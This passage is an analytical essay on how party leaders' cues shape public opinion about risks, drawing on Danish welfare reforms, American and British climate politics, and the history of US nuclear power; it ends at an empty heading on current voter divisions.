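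### When Danish parties changed sides

An experiment can show how a label affects people within a few minutes when they have to read it. The effect of real leaders taking a position is harder to measure, because parties seldom change position on a major issue and researchers usually start collecting data too late. Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021) started early enough for *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*. They interviewed the same Danes five times in 2010 and 2011, after the financial crisis, hoping that a party would announce a dramatic change in welfare policy.

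Major parties, including the prime minister's, announced two welfare cuts that surprised political observers. The first halved a widely used unemployment insurance programme, and the second would have abolished a popular early retirement scheme. The researchers had already asked people what they thought of these exact cuts, and in one case the interviews before and after the announcement were less than two months apart.

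Supporters of the parties that had changed position moved about 15 percentage points towards the new position, compared with similar people whose party had not changed. Many went from opposing the cuts to supporting them, and the change lasted. An earlier report on the same events, Slothuus and Petersen's *Political Parties as Opinion Leaders*, also found that opinion had polarized along party lines.

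Slothuus and Bisgaard found few differences within each party in how people responded, and those were small. This can fit Zaller's model, in which attentive voters respond differently from inattentive ones, because almost every Dane must have heard of a plan to abolish early retirement. When nearly everyone receives a message, attention makes less difference to who can follow it. Warnings about an obscure chemical seldom get that much coverage.

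The fifteen-point effect is at least as large as those in many experiments, even though the voters stood to lose money. Cues about a technical risk may not have as large an effect, because Danish voters understood early retirement without help and knew what their party was now asking them to accept.

### Where cues do less

Party cues can fail to sway voters who know something about the policy itself. According to Bullock (2011), in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, few people know even a little about a policy's details. In two experiments, though, those who did were influenced by the details at least as much as by their party's position. Bullock also found that cues did not stop people from thinking about the policy. This is more hopeful than what Druckman and colleagues found, perhaps because the participants in the Druckman study read about sharply opposed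 parties.

Carmines and Stimson's distinction between hard and easy issues probably applies to such details too. A party cue is likely to sway voters less if they have heard that a rule will add a certain amount to their electricity bill than if they have heard a claim about chlorine chemistry. The claim about the bill also concerns the remedy.

Personal stakes also limit how far leaders can move voters' opinions. Mullinix found that people do not blindly follow their party on an issue that is personally important to them. Slothuus and Bisgaard, in *Party over Pocketbook*, studied people with a direct interest in a policy and found that party cues moved their opinions by at least as much as in earlier work, but did not lead them to go against their self-interest. This is hard to reconcile with the Danish voters who came to support welfare cuts, unless many of them did not expect to need the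 benefits. A coal miner or someone who lives beside a reactor may therefore be harder to persuade than a voter who knows about the risk only from the news.

Some cue effects also fade. In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, American adults read party cues on five current policy issues, answered questions about them, and answered again three days later. About half of the original effect remained, and the design ruled out memory of earlier answers as the explanation. A single statement by a senator therefore probably matters much less than a position that a party repeats for years. The lasting change in Denmark is consistent with this, since the parties there kept defending the cuts.

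The size of the effect also depends heavily on the issue. Tappin (2023), in *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, reanalysed earlier data and ran a new experiment on 34 American policy issues. The choice of issue alone produced differences in effect size equal to between one-third and two-thirds of the variation among published studies. One sound study may therefore find a large effect and another almost none because they tested different issues. An estimate for oil drilling or pensions is a poor guide to the effect of a party cue on opinions about GM crops, and no single estimate from these experiments can be assumed to hold for every technical risk.

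In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller maintained that his receive-accept-sample model was sound, but wrote that his earlier book had given too much importance to the answers that leaders induce people to give in surveys, which are the opinions the model explains. He thought the book had also underrated opinions that leaders cannot easily shape and that voters may not be able to put into words. Parents' unease about a compulsory vaccine for a sexually transmitted virus may be one such opinion. Even Rick Perry could not persuade Republican legislators in Texas to accept a mandate.

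### Do leaders follow voters?

When voters divide over a risk the same way their leaders do, they may have taken either of Fiorina's two routes to sorting, changing their views to match their party or switching parties to match their views. The leaders may also have learned what their voters thought and adopted those views. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations with one poll, so they interview the same people repeatedly to see whether their opinion or their party changed first.

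Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) examined whether voters choose candidates for their policies or adopt the policies of candidates they already prefer. In one case, the American presidential election of 2000, George W. Bush proposed to let workers invest part of their Social Security taxes, which pay for public pensions, and Al Gore opposed the idea. As the campaign publicized the dispute, voters' views on the proposal came to match their choice of candidate more closely. Lenz found that most of the change came from people who learned where their preferred candidate stood and then took the same position, rather than from people choosing a candidate based on the issue. Paul Goren argued in *On Voter Competence* (2013) that voters do hold broad principles about policy and use them to choose whom to vote for. Comparing the two books, Leeper and Slothuus (2014) judged that there was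 still no firm answer on whether parties influence voters' preferences or the reverse.

The later Danish study is stronger evidence that leaders can change position before their supporters do. The reversals surprised observers, the parties' supporters had mostly opposed the cuts, and opinion changed only after the announcement. A similar shift occurred in New Zealand before a referendum on whether to replace the national flag, a subject that has little to do with ideology. The prime minister, John Key, campaigned for a new design and the opposition's leaders did not. Nicole Satherley and colleagues, who had followed the same voters over several years, found that many had moved towards their party leader's position, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Voters’ Preexisting Opinions Shift to Align with Political Party Positions*.

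Finland's centre-left government enacted a popular reform that raised the age of compulsory schooling together with an unpopular one that removed the "retirement tube", a benefit for older workers who had lost their jobs. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, in *Putting partisan influence into political context*, used a panel survey to test whether a party's influence depends on a policy's initial popularity. Support for both reforms rose among the government's voters.

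These cases don't rule out the possibility that voters also influence leaders. Researchers can observe only the reversals that parties choose to make, and a party that expected its voters to revolt would probably not have reversed its position. According to Karol, donors and campaign groups push politicians towards a position before the public hears of it, so voters who follow their leaders may indirectly be following an industry.

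Whether leaders follow voters or voters follow leaders matters for the three views. If leaders mainly follow voters, early agreement between leaders will last only until their supporters find a reason to disagree. If voters mainly follow leaders, early agreement keeps a risk from dividing voters by party for as long as the leaders maintain it, so it matters what might make them stop.

### Cues that arrive before opinions

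In Zaller's model, an early cue should move more of the people who hear it than a late one. Suppose people answer a pollster with the first consideration that comes to mind, and each one they hold is equally likely to come first. Someone who has never thought about a chemical guesses when asked a yes-or-no question about it, and says yes half the time. After accepting a party leader's argument for yes, that person has no other consideration to draw on and always says yes. Someone who already knows two arguments on each side also says yes half the time, but after accepting the leader's argument has three reasons for yes and two for no, and says yes 60 percent of the time. The same cue raises the chance of a yes by 50 percentage points in the first case and by 10 in the second.

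This supports the early-protects and early-divides views equally, because nothing in the model makes the first cue a friendly one. It also has three weaknesses as an argument that timing is decisive. First, obscure subjects get little news coverage, so few people receive an early cue. In the earlier example, attentive voters received 80 percent of messages, and the leaders' split left them 64 points apart. If thin coverage reduced that to 20 percent, the gap would be only 16 points. Second, recent considerations come to mind more easily, so a prominent dispute today can outweigh a little-noticed agreement from ten years ago. Third, the Danish parties moved their supporters by 15 points on welfare programmes that people had known for years, which suggests that a late cue can still be powerful if everyone hears it.

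None of these studies tests the claim directly, because none compared the same cue before and after people had formed an opinion. Leeper and Slothuus (2016) came closest. They surveyed the same Danes before and during a national referendum campaign, and examined whether learning their party's position led people to form an opinion and whether that opinion agreed with the party's. But they studied one issue in one campaign, so they could not compare early and late cues across issues. Kahan's nanotechnology experiment began with people who knew almost nothing about the technology, but it gave them balanced information and no party cue.

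A direct test would use many risks that few people have heard of, because Tappin found that cue effects vary considerably from one issue to another. Researchers would randomly assign people to receive a party cue either before or after reading and discussing the arguments, then interview them again months later to see whether the early cue had left a larger party gap.

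## Does early agreement between parties last? Climate change

No experiment has followed an early party cue for decades, but the history of climate change shows what happened to one. In the United States, and later in Britain, leaders of rival parties agreed for years that the danger was real and that government should respond. Both agreements broke down. American voters are now about as divided on the issue as their politicians, while British politicians have moved apart much faster than most of their voters.

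### American agreement, 1965 to 1992

The panel that advised Lyndon Johnson in 1965 warned that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels might noticeably change the climate by 2000. It thought it worth exploring ways to make the earth reflect more sunlight, perhaps by scattering bright particles over the oceans, but did not suggest burning less fuel. In 1969 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat on the staff of the Republican president Richard Nixon, warned in a memo that rising seas might one day submerge New York and Washington, but few voters heard of either warning.

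Congress passed its first climate law, the National Climate Program Act, in 1978. Jimmy Carter signed it that September, and it set up an office to coordinate federal research and forecasting. In the same year, the government banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans. The difference between funding research and restricting a product matters for the early-protects view. The climate law gave scientists a reason to defend a research programme, but it did not make any company redesign a product, so no company gained a substitute to sell or an interest in holding its competitors to the same rules.

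James Hansen told the Senate in June 1988 that he was 99 percent confident the recent warming was not a natural variation. Two months later George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised in Michigan to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect" and to hold an international conference on the environment. The first famous voices on the subject therefore did not all come from one political camp, and the early-divides view gives little reason to expect partisan division after such a start.

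Once Bush was in office, his advisers disagreed. William Reilly, the head of the EPA, wanted stronger action, while John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, distrusted the climate models and resisted targets. In June 1992 Bush signed the United Nations climate convention after American negotiators had kept binding limits out of it. Rich countries agreed only to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels. The Senate approved the treaty that October without a roll call. The same month, Bush mocked Al Gore, the Democratic candidate for vice-president and author of a book on the environment, as "Ozone Man".

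### The first proposals to cut emissions

The agreement had covered research and a treaty without penalties. Proposals that would cost someone money soon met opposition. In 1993 Bill Clinton proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels. The House passed it by six votes as part of a budget that no Republican supported, and the Senate dropped the tax. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against a treaty like Kyoto, sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska.

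Some Republicans kept looking for a remedy that both parties could support. In 2003 John McCain and the Democrat Joe Lieberman asked the Senate to cap emissions from large polluters at their 2000 level by 2010. The Senate rejected the proposal by 55 votes to 43. Six of the 51 Republicans supported it and ten Democrats did not, a gap of about 66 points between the parties. A second attempt in 2005 lost by more. Even so, in 2008 both presidential candidates, McCain and Barack Obama, promised a cap on emissions with permits that companies could trade.

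In June 2009 the House passed a bill of that kind by 219 votes to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats against, leaving a gap of about 78 points between the shares of each party in favour. The Senate never voted on it. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, had voted against the bill but accepted the science and favoured a carbon tax. He lost his 2010 primary badly. Mike Castle of Delaware, one of the eight Republicans who had voted for the bill, lost a Senate primary the same year. Both had other troubles with conservative voters, but their colleagues could conclude that supporting action on climate change was risky in a Republican primary.

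Republicans won the House that November, and the dispute spread from how to respond to climate change to the risk itself. In April 2011 the House rejected, by 240 votes to 184, an amendment that only accepted the scientific finding that humans were warming the planet. One Republican voted for it. In 2015 the Senate voted 98 to 1 that climate change was real and not a hoax, but a statement that human activity contributed to it significantly got only 50 of the 60 votes it needed. None of these measures would have changed any company's costs. If the parties had differed only over what government should do, many more Republicans could have supported them.

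### How far voters have moved apart

When Gallup first asked in 1997 whether the effects of global warming had already begun, supporters of the two parties answered almost alike. By then presidents had been receiving advice on the subject for 32 years. Guber's comparison had shown similar agreement between the parties' supporters in 1990, so the agreement between politicians was probably not why they agreed.

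The divide opened in the following decade. McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change*, pooled Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010 and found that the parties steadily moved apart. Among Democrats, people with more education were more likely to accept the science and to worry. Among Republicans, education made little difference or was associated with less concern. This roughly fits Zaller's model of what happens when leaders disagree, since educated people tend to notice more of what their leaders say. Dunlap likewise reported to Gallup that each party's supporters were following the lead of its politicians, according to Big Think's *Gallup Analysis*.

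The newest figures come from a March 2026 poll reported in Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Gallup question | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity is the main cause of warming, 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 points |
| Human activity is the main cause of warming, 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 points |
| The effects have already begun, 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 points |
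| Warming will threaten my way of life, 2026 | 68% | 12% | 56 points |
| Worry a great deal, average for 2009–2016 | 49% | 15% | 34 points |
| Worry a great deal, average since 2017 | 69% | 11% | 58 points |

The share of Democrats who blame human activity for warming rose by 18 points, while the share of Republicans, a small majority in 2001, fell by 24. More than a third of Republicans now think the effects will never begin, and only 6 percent worry a great deal, the lowest figure Gallup has recorded. Independents, 65 percent of whom blame human activity, are much closer to Democrats. Part of the change may come from people switching party, because some worried Republicans of 2001 may well call themselves independents today. The polls sampled different people each year, so they cannot measure how many switched.

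The gap is just as wide on government action. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) surveyed 3,524 adults in the same month. According to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more, a gap of 56 points. The gap has not fallen below 51 points in the decade that Pew has asked the question. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as supporters of that party and Gallup does not, yet the two find gaps of similar size.

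Climate policy has changed with the party in power. In his second term, Donald Trump has quickly reversed Biden-era and older climate policies, and in January 2026 he announced that the United States would leave the convention that Bush had signed.

### Evidence that voters followed politicians

Congress divided before the public did, which suggests that voters followed their leaders. Merkley and Stecula (2020) tested this in *Party Cues in the News*. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of public scepticism for every year from 1986 to 2014, and for every quarter from 2001. They then used a computer to count possible causes in news coverage, including statements by politicians. Changes in scepticism tracked the cues from politicians, particularly Democrats, even among Republican voters. They call this a backlash, in which Republicans heard prominent Democrats demand action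 on the climate and took it as a reason to doubt the problem.

The two trends may share a cause, however. Democrats talked about climate policy a great deal in 2009, when they were trying to pass the House bill, but unemployment was also high that year and people had other worries. The researchers therefore also ran an experiment in which they showed party cues to 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The results supported the backlash explanation, though Mechanical Turk workers are not a random sample of the country.

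If the backlash is real, a politician who champions action on a risk may reduce support for it among the other party's voters. That fits the version of the early-divides view in which partisan division depends on how an issue enters politics. It doesn't fit the version in which division depends on an early date, because Democratic leaders became the main voices on climate long after 1978.

In the autumn of 1997, the Clinton administration campaigned for a climate treaty at Kyoto. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser surveyed Americans before and after the campaign for *The Impact of the Fall 1997 Debate About Global Warming on American Public Opinion* (2000). Overall public opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart.

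Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, tested whether conservatives doubt climate science simply because of their values, whatever politicians say. The paper compared climate with evolution, another subject on which many conservatives reject a scientific consensus. If values alone were responsible, conservatives who follow the news closely should be no more sceptical than those who ignore it. That was true of evolution, but on climate, how much news conservatives took in was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubt. Tesler also compared periods, countries and experimental groups that differed in how often people heard ideological cues, and found that public opinion on warming changed with the cues.

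People choose which news to watch, so the comparison with evolution does not completely rule out other differences between attentive and inattentive conservatives. Close elections provide a cleaner test because chance largely decides them. States where a Republican narrowly won the race for governor should otherwise be like states where one narrowly lost. *Political Parties and Climate Change Skepticism* (Meyer 2018) compared the two groups and found that a Republican victory significantly reduced residents' belief in global warming. A governor also sets policy and appoints officials, so the result is good evidence that the party in office matters but weaker evidence that speeches are the reason.

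Carmichael and Brulle (2017), in *Elite Cues, Media Coverage, and Public Concern*, asked what raises or lowers concern about climate change in the whole population. They analysed quarterly data from 2001 to 2013 using path analysis, which estimates chains of influence. News coverage affected concern, and coverage depended largely on what political leaders were saying and on the state of the economy. Extreme weather had little effect. These findings help explain why a heatwave or a new scientific report has seldom closed the gap between the parties. But because the study measured concern across the whole public, it cannot explain why one party's voters grew more worried as the other's grew less so.

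*Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) attributes the strength of partisan cues to how few people can judge climate science for themselves.

### Companies and organized doubt

The studies of cues don't explain why Republican politicians changed their minds. The historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway offered an explanation in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). They traced how a few American physicists, including Frederick Seitz and Fred Singer, publicly challenged the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain, ozone and then climate. Conservative think tanks gave them a platform, and companies with something to lose paid for much of the work. Oreskes and Conway argue that these men, who had built their careers in the Cold War, also saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism. The physicists only had to persuade the public that scientists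 were still arguing, not prove that the climate was safe.

In 1989, oil, coal, car and electricity companies formed a lobby called the Global Climate Coalition. Its technical advisers wrote in 1995 that nobody could deny the basic science of the greenhouse effect, but the group kept telling the public and politicians that the role of humans was uncertain. A plan drawn up at the American Petroleum Institute in 1998 defined victory as the point when ordinary citizens recognized uncertainties in climate science.

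Jacques, Dunlap and Freeman (2008), in *The Organisation of Denial*, examined 141 books sceptical of environmental problems and linked more than 92 percent of them to conservative think tanks. Farrell (2016), in *Corporate Funding and Ideological Polarization About Climate Change*, collected 40,785 texts that 164 sceptical organizations had produced between 1993 and 2013. Organizations with corporate funding were more likely to have written texts meant to divide opinion, and they wrote on different themes from the rest. Neither study measured whether voters read this material or believed it.

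Industry opposition alone does not easily explain the partisan split, mainly because of timing. The Global Climate Coalition had been active for eight years when Gallup found little difference between Republicans and Democrats in 1997. The campaign seems to have supplied politicians with arguments and donations, and voters divided only after those politicians began to use the arguments. Studies of party cues explain well why voters then divided, including how Republicans reacted to Democrats, but not where the cues came from.

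Ozone is a useful comparison, because Singer and several conservative politicians disputed that science too, but their challenge failed once chemical companies had substitutes to sell. Some companies also changed course on climate. BP, Shell and Ford had left the Global Climate Coalition by 2000, and it closed in 2002. But most coal and oil companies had no comparable substitute to sell, and by then their donations were going mainly to Republicans.

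### Conservatives in other countries

If conservative values were enough to make people doubt the climate evidence, conservatives everywhere would be sceptical. In the spring of 2016, researchers asked 5,323 people in 25 countries and territories the same questions about the causes of climate change and where they placed themselves between left and right, then calculated the correlation between the two answers. A correlation of 0 means no connection, and 1 would mean that politics perfectly predicted scepticism.

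The correlation between conservatism and climate scepticism was 0.44 in the United States, the highest of the 25 countries. It was 0.30 in Australia, 0.16 in Canada and 0.08 in Britain, the last too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also tested other measures of conservatism and belief in conspiracy theories, and about three-quarters of all the correlations were not significant. The United States was the only country where all of them were. After removing people who failed an attention check, the researchers had only about 160 respondents per country, so they could easily have missed a weak link. Even so, conservatism evidently does not produce climate scepticism on its own.

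The link between right-wing views and scepticism was stronger in countries that emit more carbon dioxide per person. This fits the explanation based on cost and interests, since those countries have larger fossil fuel industries and their people would have to change their lives more. The researchers noted that they could not show what caused what.

Party divides have since grown in Western Europe. *Europeans' climate consciousness* compares the European Social Survey of 2016–17 with that of 2020–22. Concern about the climate rose overall, but in Western Europe it rose more on the left than on the right and barely changed among voters for the populist right. In the United States, by contrast, Republicans moved away from the scientific view.

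### Britain's Climate Change Act

Britain is the better test of whether early agreement lasts, because its parties agreed on a binding law. Conservative prime minister Margaret Thatcher warned about climate change at the United Nations in 1989. In 2005 two Friends of the Earth campaigners, Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams, drafted a bill built around five-year limits on emissions. MPs from the three main parties introduced it together, according to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025), but the Labour government resisted it. David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, was trying to improve his party's image and published his own draft bill in September 2006. David Miliband, the Labour environment secretary, said Labour could not be the only major party opposed, and the government dropped its opposition that November.

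The parties agreed because both were competing for voters who wanted action, and neither had much to gain from opposing it.

The House of Commons passed the Climate Change Bill on October 28, 2008, by 463 votes to 3, according to *Climate Bill to demand that international aviation emissions are ‘taken account of’* (2008) by AEF, an aviation campaign group. Carbon Brief counts 465 in favour, including 131 Conservatives, and five Conservatives against, probably because it includes the tellers, the MPs who count the votes. The Act required emissions in 2050 to be at least 80 percent below their 1990 level. It also required governments to set five-year limits on emissions, called "carbon budgets", about twelve years ahead, and created an independent committee to advise them. Theresa May, a Conservative prime minister, raised the target to 100 percent, or net zero, in 2019. When a Conservative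 government set the sixth budget in 2021, MPs considered it in a committee without a full Commons debate, according to ECIU's *Analysis* of the process.

The Conservative position then changed within a few years. Rishi Sunak weakened some net-zero policies as prime minister in 2023. On October 2, 2025, Kemi Badenoch, who became leader after the party lost power, promised to repeal the Act. May called this a "catastrophic mistake" that broke with 17 years of consensus, according to Carbon Brief's *Badenoch backlash*. At the party conference that month, Claire Coutinho attacked the Act as central planning. Eighteen months earlier, as energy secretary, she had written of an unwavering commitment to its targets.

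The parties' first vote on a carbon budget since the pledge came on June 24, 2026. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) records 329 votes for the seventh budget and 93 against. All 264 Labour MPs and all 50 Liberal Democrats who voted supported it. All 85 Conservatives who voted opposed it, as did all six MPs who voted from Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. By Carbon Brief's figures, about 96 percent of the Conservatives who voted on the original Act in 2008 had supported it. The day before the Commons vote, the House of Lords voted 61 to 60 to regret the order's effects on energy prices and industry, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026), though such a motion does not block an order.

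Hannon et al. (2026), in *Stick or twist?*, describe the Conservative reversal as an attempt to match Reform, which competes for similar voters and had promised in 2024 to scrap net zero. If they are right, competition between parties first produced the agreement and later ended it. Cameron had feared losing voters who wanted more climate action, and Badenoch had reason to fear losing voters to a rival on the right.

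Cost also played a part, even though official estimates of the cost of meeting the targets had fallen. The Conservative Party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) blames the law for higher energy bills and lost industry. When Parliament passed the Act, the estimated cost of an 80 percent cut in emissions was about 1 percent of national income a year. By 2025, the government's advisers put the net cost of reaching net zero at 0.2 percent, or about £70 per person a year, Carbon Brief reports. But household bills had risen sharply, mainly because of the price of gas, and voters notice their bills more readily than an official estimate.

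In their document, the Conservatives also say that they are not giving up on tackling climate change, and Badenoch has said that "climate change is real". The British parties have therefore divided mostly over the remedy. American Republicans also began by opposing remedies and later disputed the cause. Britain's Conservatives have not yet disputed the cause, but they may be at an early stage of the same process.

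### How far British voters have followed

More in Common's *Local and Devolved Elections Climate Report* (2026) found that about 60 percent of the public still supported net zero, though party leaders' positions had changed a great deal. In an earlier webinar, More in Common reported that support among Conservative voters had fallen from 65 to 41 percent in about a year, while the gap between them and Labour voters had grown from 8 to 24 points. These figures imply that Labour support also fell, from 73 to 65 percent.

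In 2025 King's College London's *UK's sense of urgency on net zero and support for climate policies* reported a similar gap when it grouped people by their vote in the 2024 election. Net zero by 2050 or sooner was supported by 79 percent of Labour voters, 53 percent of Conservative voters and 26 percent of Reform voters. The 26-point gap between Labour and Conservative voters is about half the American party gap on climate policy, while the 53-point gap between Labour and Reform voters is close to the American one.

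IPPR's *Revealed* argues that politicians and the press have invented a backlash among voters. It found that only 4 percent of people switching from Labour to Reform gave climate or net zero as a reason. This is good evidence that the issue does not decide many votes, but voters can divide by party on an issue without voting because of it. The sharp fall among Conservative supporters looks more like the start of the pattern that American voters followed after 1997.

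### Was climate change early or late?

The answer depends on which government action counts. The table measures three of them against the reference points for climate change.

| Reference point | US research law, 1978 | First US Senate vote on an emissions cap, 2003 | British Climate Change Act, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning, 1965 | 13 years after | 38 years after | 43 years after |
| First commercial use, 1712 | 266 years after | 291 years after | 296 years after |
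| Wide public attention, 1988 | 10 years before | 15 years after | 20 years after |

If timing is measured by general party conflict, the American research law came early and the vote on a cap came late. The distance between the parties in the House of Representatives grew from about 0.5 in 1978 to roughly 0.9 by 2003.

Only the research law was early by any of these measures, and supporters of the early-protects view can fairly object that it restricted nothing. Congress never passed an early limit on emissions, so American climate policy does not show that one would have failed. It does count against the weaker hope that parties that study a danger together for long enough will later agree on what to do about it.

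Britain is harder to reconcile with this view. Parliament acted late, but before the parties had divided, and passed the Climate Change Act with nearly every Conservative vote. The Act set binding targets and created a permanent advisory body, and five Conservative prime ministers governed under it. When the party's leaders planned to repeal it, business leaders and former prime minister Theresa May objected but could not change the leaders' position. The Act is still in force, and the Conservatives would have to win a majority at the next election, due by August 2029, to repeal it.

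## Can a party divide narrow again? Nuclear power

American party leaders largely agree on nuclear power again after about forty years on different sides, though the parties remain divided on climate change. Nuclear power is also the hardest case for the view that early government action protects an issue from partisan division, because the federal government took charge of the technology before there was an industry to regulate, and the parties' agreement broke down anyway.

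### One committee for everything nuclear

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which set up the AEC, was mostly about weapons and secrecy. It also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the agency. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five members from either chamber could belong to the same party.

The Joint Committee alone handled every bill on nuclear power, civilian or military. Congress normally sends a subject to separate House and Senate committees, and rival committees often claim a share of it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, the Joint Committee was the only permanent joint committee in modern times with the power to legislate, and it could see restricted data that other committees could not. A member of Congress who doubted the safety of a reactor had almost nowhere else to ask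 for a hearing, and the committee's own members generally wanted more reactors.

*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000) attributes the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies into the nuclear field, more to fear that Britain or the Soviet Union would take the lead in peaceful atomic power than to a shortage of electricity. Both parties shared that fear. The companies were more hesitant, and a General Electric manager told the committee in 1954 that accidents were possible however careful the industry was.

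Insurers were unwilling to cover a large accident, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, named after two Democrats on the Joint Committee. Operators had to buy all the private insurance they could get, then about $60 million, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Victims could claim no more than that total, about 8 percent of the $7 billion in damage that the AEC's accident study had estimated. Opponents later asked why an industry that called itself safe needed such a law.

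The committee had already faced a dispute over safety. In January 1956 a group of power companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build an advanced reactor, later named Fermi 1, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's safety advisers reported privately that they had too little information to be sure it would not endanger the public. The AEC approved construction anyway. Democrats on the Joint Committee protested, and labour unions sued but eventually lost in the Supreme Court.

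The Democrats on the committee wanted nuclear power to grow, and they settled for changes in procedure. Otherwise, a Democratic attack on a Republican administration over reactor safety could have started a party divide twenty years early. The 1957 law required the advisers to publish their reports and the AEC to hold a public hearing on each reactor. Local opponents later used those hearings to fight reactors.

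### How the agreement broke

In October 1966 part of the fuel in the Fermi 1 reactor melted, and the press hardly noticed. The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani studied this lack of coverage, among other things, in *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989). They first used writings by the industry and its critics to list rival interpretations of nuclear power, which they called packages. Then they coded how often each package appeared in television news, news magazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated columns around major events between 1945 and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986.

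Until the late 1960s, one package, which presented nuclear power as progress, had almost no competition. Reporters who followed it had little to say about an accident that hurt nobody. By the time of Three Mile Island in 1979, there were several others. One presented the technology as beyond human control, another presented companies and officials as accountable to nobody, and a third presented solar power and energy saving as a gentler path. Supporters could now also argue that reactors reduced dependence on foreign oil. Gamson and Modigliani did not claim that coverage simply caused opinion to change, and none of their packages belonged to a party. But distrust of corporations and enthusiasm for solar power appealed more to the left, so the newer arguments were easier to sort by party than the promise of progress had been.

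Opposition began at particular sites. Residents of Bodega Bay in California fought a plant planned close to the San Andreas fault, and the company dropped the plan in 1964. Later in the decade, critics elsewhere objected to the hot water that plants discharged into rivers and lakes. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the AEC had to take environmental harm seriously when it licensed reactors. The Sierra Club came out against new plants in 1974.

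The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones made nuclear power their main example of how a "policy monopoly" collapses. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they describe this as an arrangement in which an industry and friendly officials control both the decisions on a subject and the public's understanding of it. They traced attention to nuclear power and other issues over decades through magazine indexes, the *New York Times*, records of Congress and directories of associations. They argue that a monopoly can look permanent but may fall quickly once its opponents find another institution willing to hear them.

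*Nuclear Cognition* (De Kirby and Nordhaus, 2022), a report for the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, summarizes the order of events that Baumgartner and Jones found. Critics publicized doubts among a minority of experts, press coverage grew and turned hostile, Congress and the courts became involved, and public opinion changed last. Surveys before 1977 still found that 70 to 80 percent of Americans favoured nuclear power, and in June 1976 Californians voted about two to one against a measure that could have shut down the state's reactors.

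Congress had already abolished the AEC in 1974 and given its safety work to the new NRC. In January 1977 the House took away the Joint Committee's power over legislation, and that summer both chambers passed a law to abolish it, as the Congressional Record shows. Several committees could now hold hearings on reactors, and critics led some of them.

The parties' leaders also moved apart on nuclear power. In their 1976 platform, the Democrats wanted to keep dependence on it to the minimum necessary. In 1980 they promised to retire reactors as alternatives became available, while the Republicans called for faster use of nuclear energy. The Three Mile Island accident happened between those two elections, in March 1979, when millions of people had just seen *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-disaster at a reactor. Joseph Hendrie, then head of the NRC, later said that he and his colleagues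 had been "like blind men stumbling around in the dark", according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Power in America* (1985). By the mid-to-late 1980s, some surveys found support for nuclear power below 40 percent.

The industry was already declining before the accident. Construction costs had been rising for years, and demand for electricity had grown more slowly than utilities expected. Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power*, put more weight on politics, arguing that activists, worried citizens and the mass media had taken decisions away from the experts. Delays caused by opponents also raised costs, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

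### Secrecy or an early start?

The parties in Congress broadly agreed on nuclear power from 1954 until about 1976. This is the case's best evidence for the early-protects view, but secrecy may explain the agreement instead. Voters and most politicians may not have known enough to disagree. The Joint Committee met in closed session, as Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004) notes, and outsiders could seldom check what the AEC told it. In 1956 Democrats attacked the AEC over safety as soon as they learned of one confidential report.

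The dates only partly fit this explanation. The 1954 Act ended the government's monopoly on technical information. The accident study was public in 1957, and the advisers' reports became public under a law passed that year. A critic in 1965 could have read a good deal about the dangers, but only one committee in Congress had the authority to act on them. That exclusive control lasted until the 1970s and ended at about the same time as the agreement between the parties, so it probably mattered more than secrecy. Parties can also agree without secrecy or exclusive control, as they did on ozone, where scientists, reporters and several agencies argued about CFCs in public from 1974.

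An early start delayed the partisan division over nuclear power by about two decades but did not prevent it. People who think early action protects against such division can answer that the government promoted nuclear power early and restrained it late, whereas the early spray-can rules restrained CFCs. That distinction is fair, and it narrows their claim to early laws that restrain a technology. Both kinds of early law create defenders, but the defenders of the 1954 Act were reactor builders and the agency that had encouraged them, and critics in the 1970s could present that alliance as the problem.

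### How far apart voters are now

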